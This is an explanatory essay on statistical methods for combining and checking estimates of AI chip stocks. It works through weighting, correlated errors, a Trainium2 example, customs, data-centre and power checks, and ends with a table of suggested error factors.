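When several analysts estimate the same number, the usual method is inverse-variance weighting. Each estimate's weight is one divided by its variance, and because the errors are factors, the average uses logarithms:

ln x̂ = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / σᵢ²

Here x̂ is the combined estimate. An estimate with a factor of 1.2 gets about five times the weight of one with a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1 / √(Σ wᵢ).

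In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) proposed giving more weight to forecasts with smaller past errors. Clemen (1989) reviewed later research in *Combining Forecasts* and concluded that such weights often do no better than a simple average. One reason is that forecasters have to estimate the weights, often from a short record. Chip estimates have an especially short record, so unequal weights are worth the trouble only when one estimate is clearly much better than another.

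Correlation between the estimates usually matters more than the exact weights. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly it reduces the value of extra opinions. If n equally uncertain estimates have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
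|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

At ρ = 0.7, even an unlimited number of estimates would be worth only 1.4 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for chip counts. Suppose two analysts divide Nvidia's revenue by the same reported price, which is uncertain by a factor of 1.15, but independently estimate how the revenue splits between chips, with an uncertainty factor of 1.1. The shared price then accounts for 68% of the variance in each count, so the correlation is 0.68.

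Analysts rarely publish enough detail to calculate ρ, but a forecaster can group estimates by the evidence behind them, average each group, and then combine the averages. For example, ChinaTalk's Huawei figures come from Epoch, and Epoch's 2025 figure largely follows SemiAnalysis, so the three should count as one estimate.

Shared errors can also make a comparison more certain than it looks. Epoch AI notes that two companies' estimated ranges for Nvidia chip counts may overlap only because both depend on Nvidia's uncertain total sales. An error in that total would raise or lower both counts together, so the ranking could still be fairly certain.

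### A worked example: Trainium2

Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips allows a test of the method on the number in existence at the end of 2025. Epoch's data-centre model gives 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, or a factor of 1.44 either way. Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast for 2025 plus a quarter for 2024, based on SemiAnalysis's chart, gives about 1.4 million. The forecast has no published range, so the calculation assumes a 90% factor of 1.5.

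| | Data-centre estimate | Packaging estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 90% factor | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| σ | 0.222 | 0.247 |
| Weight | 55% | 45% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.55 × ln 1.9 + 0.45 × ln 1.4 = 0.505, which corresponds to about 1.7 million chips. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is 1.3 to 2.2 million. Before rounding, the combined estimate is 18% above Amazon's count, which is inside the range.

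Both widths, including Epoch's, are judgements. The combined estimate would be 1.5 million with a packaging factor of 1.2 and 1.8 million with a factor of 2. Equal weights would give 1.6 million.

The errors probably aren't fully independent either, because both estimates use SemiAnalysis's work on Amazon's chips. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same weights, the range widens to 1.2–2.3 million.

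The example also relies on hindsight, because Epoch wrote up its 1.9 million estimate after Amazon's disclosure. Its original estimate was 2.5 million. Combining that with the packaging estimate, using the same weights, also gives 1.9 million. This is 38% too high, about half the error of the original estimate alone.

### Checking against customs records

Customs records come from governments, so forecasters can use them to test an estimate without relying on analysts' industry contacts. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced an import database that combines customs records with data on domestic production. Epoch used this database to estimate that China's share of compute is about 10%.

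Trade codes don't isolate AI chips. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) uses three codes for servers, graphics cards and related parts. World imports under these codes were $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65% in a year. But they were already about $278 billion in 2022 (Federal Reserve, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*). Nvidia earned only about $11 billion from computing products that year, so most of that trade must have been in other goods.

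The United States has a separate code for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think many GPUs enter the country inside servers or on larger boards, which have other codes. World totals can also count a chip twice, for example if it goes from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to the United States.

The choice of codes changes the growth rate as well as the total. American imports under the three codes were 3.3 times as high in the first seven months of 2025 as in the same months of 2023. *Trade in AI-Related Products* counts everything that goes into building and running AI infrastructure, and puts growth from 2023 to 2025 at 73%. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* gives almost the same growth rate and a 2025 total of $379 billion. A forecaster who used the broad measure to check growth in chip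 sales would wrongly conclude that analysts had overstated that growth.

Countries don't always classify the same goods alike. In July 2025, American and Taiwanese records both showed about $13 billion of trade under the three codes, but the American figure for one server code was 2.3 times the Taiwanese one. Over the first seven months of the year, the two countries' totals differed by about 3%, although in some months the gap was nearly 40%. A forecaster can remove much of this disagreement by combining the codes and using longer periods. Longer periods also reduce the effect of buyers stocking up before new trade restrictions. Imports by China and Hong Kong more than doubled between February and March 2025, then fell by about a third in April.

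Disagreements between two countries' records can be evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Misclassification could explain some of the gap, so the gap doesn't give a chip count. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It warns that its tally is almost certainly too low, because it includes only chips that the records name explicitly.

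### Checking against data centres and power

Satellite images show when a data centre is under construction, and building permits can show its size and electrical equipment. An analyst can then estimate how many chips it holds without knowing their price. But neither source reliably shows which chips are inside. For example, Amazon has confirmed that its Indiana site uses Trainium2, but Epoch had no such confirmation for Amazon's Mississippi site.

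The databases are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve economists used an older Epoch database of AI supercomputers that covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. To get a world total, a forecaster would have to multiply its figure by 5 to 10, which adds a twofold uncertainty on top of any errors at individual sites. Epoch's newer data-centre database covers less than half of the global stock.

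The totals are a poor guide to quarterly growth because they jump when large sites open. In the older database, American capacity grew by less than 1% between February and June 2025, then by 24% in July. The database also had no Chinese figures for the first half of that year. The totals lag deliveries too, because they include chips only once a site starts running.

Adding up many sites reduces the error much less if the sites' errors are correlated. For 60 sites of similar size, each with an error factor of 1.7, the total would have an error factor of 1.07 if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the analyst assumed too many chips per megawatt everywhere, it would be about 1.34.

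Power capacity is often easier to find than a chip count, since cloud companies publish it for investors, but it is hard to know what the number covers. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but CoreWeave's disclosures imply about 1,470 watts per Hopper once the rest of the computing equipment is included. A gigawatt of computing equipment would therefore support about 680,000 Hoppers, compared with 1.4 million if the forecaster divided by the chip's rating alone. Cooling and other building systems need additional power.

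CoreWeave also shows that a power check can be less independent than it looks. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and used the company's power capacity to estimate the chips added that year. As a check, Epoch multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by the computing power per megawatt at OpenAI's Abilene site and got 734,000 H100e, 6% less. Because both figures depend on CoreWeave's power capacity, the comparison tests the assumed computing power per megawatt but can't reveal an error in the 850 megawatts.

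Abilene uses Blackwells, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were older Hoppers. If we apply Abilene's ratio only to the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025, and count the roughly 249,000 Hoppers from earlier years separately, we get a total of 672,000 H100e, 14% below Epoch's estimate.

CoreWeave's revenue is better evidence. If Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and 80% of the chips are rented, Epoch's count implies revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But the match depends on the assumed share of chips rented. At 90%, the same chips would have earned about $5.5 billion.

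### Closed experts or open models?

Forecasters disagree about how far to trust specialists who keep their methods private. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis on Huawei for its semiconductor expertise and its detail. Specialists can also talk to suppliers and buyers. Closed sources have sometimes been better, as when Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast for Trainium2 was much more accurate than Epoch's open model. Epoch also changed its TPU estimates substantially after experts commented on them.

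Open estimates have the advantage that outsiders can find out why they are wrong. Anyone can examine the assumptions behind Epoch's Trainium2 count, but nobody outside Omdia can examine those behind Omdia's count of Meta's chips. Forecasters also can't judge how correlated a closed estimate is with others, because they can't see how much the estimates share. Open models have some of the same problem, since Epoch's use many prices from closed sources.

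Ideally, a forecaster would weight the estimates by past accuracy. Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a method that weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. For chip analysts, company disclosures could provide those answers. But the method usually uses about ten questions, and most chip analysts have published estimates that can be checked against only one or two disclosures. One good result for Morgan Stanley isn't enough to rank it above Epoch in general.

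For Huawei, the choice of weights changes the central estimate only moderately. Bernstein's chip counts imply 389,000 H100e for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's imply 554,000. Weighting the two equally gives a geometric mean of 464,000, compared with Epoch's 530,000. At the 66% yearly growth Epoch expects for Huawei, that difference would move a forecast by about three months.

The effect on the range is more serious, because Epoch's 90% interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes Bernstein's figure. A reasonable compromise is to favour the specialist with the better explanation for the central estimate, but widen the range to include other credible analysts' figures. For Huawei, that would mean a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate, instead of Epoch's 1.17.

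### Suggested error factors

The factors in the table are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections. No statistical study supports the exact values, and a forecaster with better information should change them. Each factor gives a rough 90% range, so a world total of 20 million H100e with a factor of 1.3 has a range of about 15 million to 26 million.

These factors also suggest that better data on chips from companies other than Nvidia would help most. Nvidia accounts for about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If Nvidia's total is uncertain by a factor of 1.2 and the combined total for the other 7 million H100e by a factor of 1.6, the other chips contribute about two-thirds of the variance in the world total, although they provide only a third of the computing power. If the errors were independent, the world total would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.2,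 but the table uses 1.3 because some errors are shared.

| Type of figure | 90% factor | Main evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| A company's own chip count, with a clear unit and date | 1.1 | Uncertainty about the date and meaning of Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" chips |
| Nvidia's total sales in H100e, from revenue | 1.2 | Epoch's total was 7% below Nvidia's count |
| Nvidia's sales of one chip generation | 1.25 | Epoch undercounted Blackwells by 15% |
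| One hyperscaler's Nvidia purchases | 1.5 | Omdia's figures for four cloud companies were 25% below Nvidia's count |
| A listed Chinese chipmaker's sales, before its annual report | 1.3 | Goldman Sachs overestimated Cambricon's sales by 21% |
| Huawei's output in H100e | 1.5 | SemiAnalysis's figures imply 43% more computing power than Bernstein's |
| Google's TPUs in H100e | 1.6 | One revision added 36%, and price estimates for the v7 run from $8,000 to $13,000 |
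| Another own-design chip, from data centres or packaging | 2 | Epoch's first Trainium2 estimate was 79% too high |
| Another own-design chip, from one unexplained count | 4 | Omdia's figure for Meta was probably two to five times too high |
| Smuggled chips | 2.5 | Epoch's own range has a factor of 2.3, and nobody has measured the detection rate |
| TSMC's packaging capacity, a year ahead | 1.5 | Forecasts for 2026 ran from 88,000 to 140,000 wafers a month |
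| World total sold, in H100e | 1.3 | The factors for Nvidia and other chips, with an allowance for shared errors |
| World total in service, in H100e | 1.4 | As above, with a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters |
| Yearly growth in computing power sold | 1.2 | Epoch's two published rates are 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold |
| A report seller's market size for a past year | 3 or more | Four of seven estimates for 2024 were below Nvidia's sales alone |
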